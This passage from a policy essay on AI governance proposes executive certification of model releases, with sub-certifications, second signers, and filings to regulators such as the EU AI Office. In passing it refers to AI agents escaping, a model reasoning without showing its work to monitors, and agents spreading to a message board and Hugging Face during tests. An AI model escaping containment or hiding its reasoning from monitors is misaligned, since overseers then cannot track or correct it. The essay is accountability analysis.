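In *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI*, Santoro (2026) warns that the human reviewer often appears only at the end, after others have set the system's objectives and limits. The essay *The decision no one authored* adds that a firm may be able to name the person responsible for a decision that person never really evaluated. A signature would identify the responsible executive but could not guarantee that they had evaluated the decision.

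Sub-certification would help if each manager answered a question within his own knowledge. The head of security could state whether any agent had escaped in the past three months, and the head of testing could state which tests the model had failed. The chief executive would be liable if he ignored a worrying answer or accepted an empty one. This would not uncover facts that nobody knew, but at OpenAI in July, people close to the decision already knew some of the most important facts.

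The experiments on accountability also suggest warning the chief executive, before he has made up his mind, that he will have to defend the release.

### Forced speech

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects its chief executive from having to sign. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services in advertisements. Opinions are harder to compel. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking California from making online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement was probably unconstitutional even though the reports would have gone to the state, not the public.

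In the Astra statement, the refusal rate of 91.5 per cent and the chief executive's approval of the release are facts. Whether the safeguards are good enough is a matter of opinion, and it is disputed. A cautious legislature would require the facts but not a declaration that the model is safe. Little would be lost, because a person who signs "I knew this and approved the release" has shown that he found the risk acceptable.

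American executives have certified company accounts since 2002, but courts have usually given the government more freedom to regulate what companies tell investors than other company speech. Courts may or may not allow the government the same freedom over statements about an AI model.

### A signer chosen to take the blame

If the law let the company choose the signer, the company could appoint a well-paid vice-president for compliance and dismiss him after the first disaster. Requiring the chief executive to sign prevents this. But this may be unfair to him if the board or a large investor forced the release, so the signed statement should record any instruction he received from them.

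A chief executive could still make a scapegoat of a subordinate, such as a head of testing whose sub-certification turned out to be wrong. The rule on reasonable steps, which prevented TSB's technology chief from escaping responsibility by citing his supplier's letter, limits this risk.

### When the chief executive is the danger

A chief executive who wants to beat a rival to market with a model his staff think unsafe will sign without hesitation. If he wants to use a powerful model secretly for his own ends, he will not sign anything, because he will not tell anyone.

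In the first case a second signature could help, if the second signer can refuse without losing his job. Anthropic already has two officers share the decision on its Risk Reports. At OpenAI the chief executive or his delegate appoints the safety advisers, which makes them a weaker check. A law could require the board to appoint the second signer and to explain any dismissal to the government.

The two people should also vouch for different things, the second signer for the evidence and the chief executive for the decision. Otherwise each may assume that the other has checked. None of this helps much if the chief executive controls the board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta by holding a majority of the shareholders' votes.

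An outside recipient is harder to dismiss, and Europe already has one in the EU's AI Office. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that, under Europe's code of practice, a report on how far people can monitor a model's reasoning becomes a filing to that office. Developers must also report serious incidents to the office without undue delay, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that much depends on how the law defines a serious incident.

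The recipient needs some power to act. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. But the judge could do so only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would cause losses above $1 billion or leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. So the department might have read a worrying statement about the tests of 7 July and had no grounds to stop them. It could still have asked what had happened in June, and might have heard about the message board before the agents reached Hugging Face.

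When someone uses the model secretly, a second signature or a recipient helps only if somebody else finds out. An engineer who sees the model running and knows that no statement exists would have clear evidence of a breach to report, which is an advantage of covering internal use. To prevent the misuse itself, the company would need technical controls that keep even its chief executive from running the model alone.
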